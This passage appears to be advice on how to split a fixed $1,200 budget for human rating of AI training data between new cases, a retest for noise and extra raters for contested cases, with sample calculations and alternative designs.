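For a training set meant to reflect shared judgments, five raters per case is a reasonable starting point, because a new case costs five times as much as another answer. But if the developer spends everything on one round, nobody will know how much of the disagreement is noise. A better plan uses a quarter of the money to find out:

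| Purchase | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 900 new cases, with five raters each | 4,500 | $900 |
| A retest of 200 random cases with the same raters a week later, half of the cases reworded | 1,000 | $150 |
| Ten new raters for each of 150 cases that split three to two | 1,500 | $150 |
| Total | 7,000 | $1,200 |

The retest costs $100 for answers and $50 for rewriting 100 cases. If 15% of the 500 answers to unchanged cases differ the second time, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same rater are related. Comparing that 15% with the rate for reworded cases shows how much rewording adds to the inconsistency. Some raters won't return, so the developer should invite more than the plan needs.

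The developer should count the ten new answers to each split case separately from the original five, which look unusually divided because the case was chosen for being split. If 90% of people agree about a case, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten new answers will match, compared with only 11% if people are evenly divided. Reversing the question for a random half of the raters in the main round adds almost nothing to the cost.

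To find out which of two finished models better predicts the majority view, the developer should instead buy 2,000 cases with one answer each. To model how individuals choose between kidney patients, the developer can generate the pairs by computer at almost no cost and pay 20 people for 600 answers each. Each person could judge 500 different pairs once and another 20 pairs five times, spread over five days. Each person would work for five hours, and the total cost would again be $1,200.
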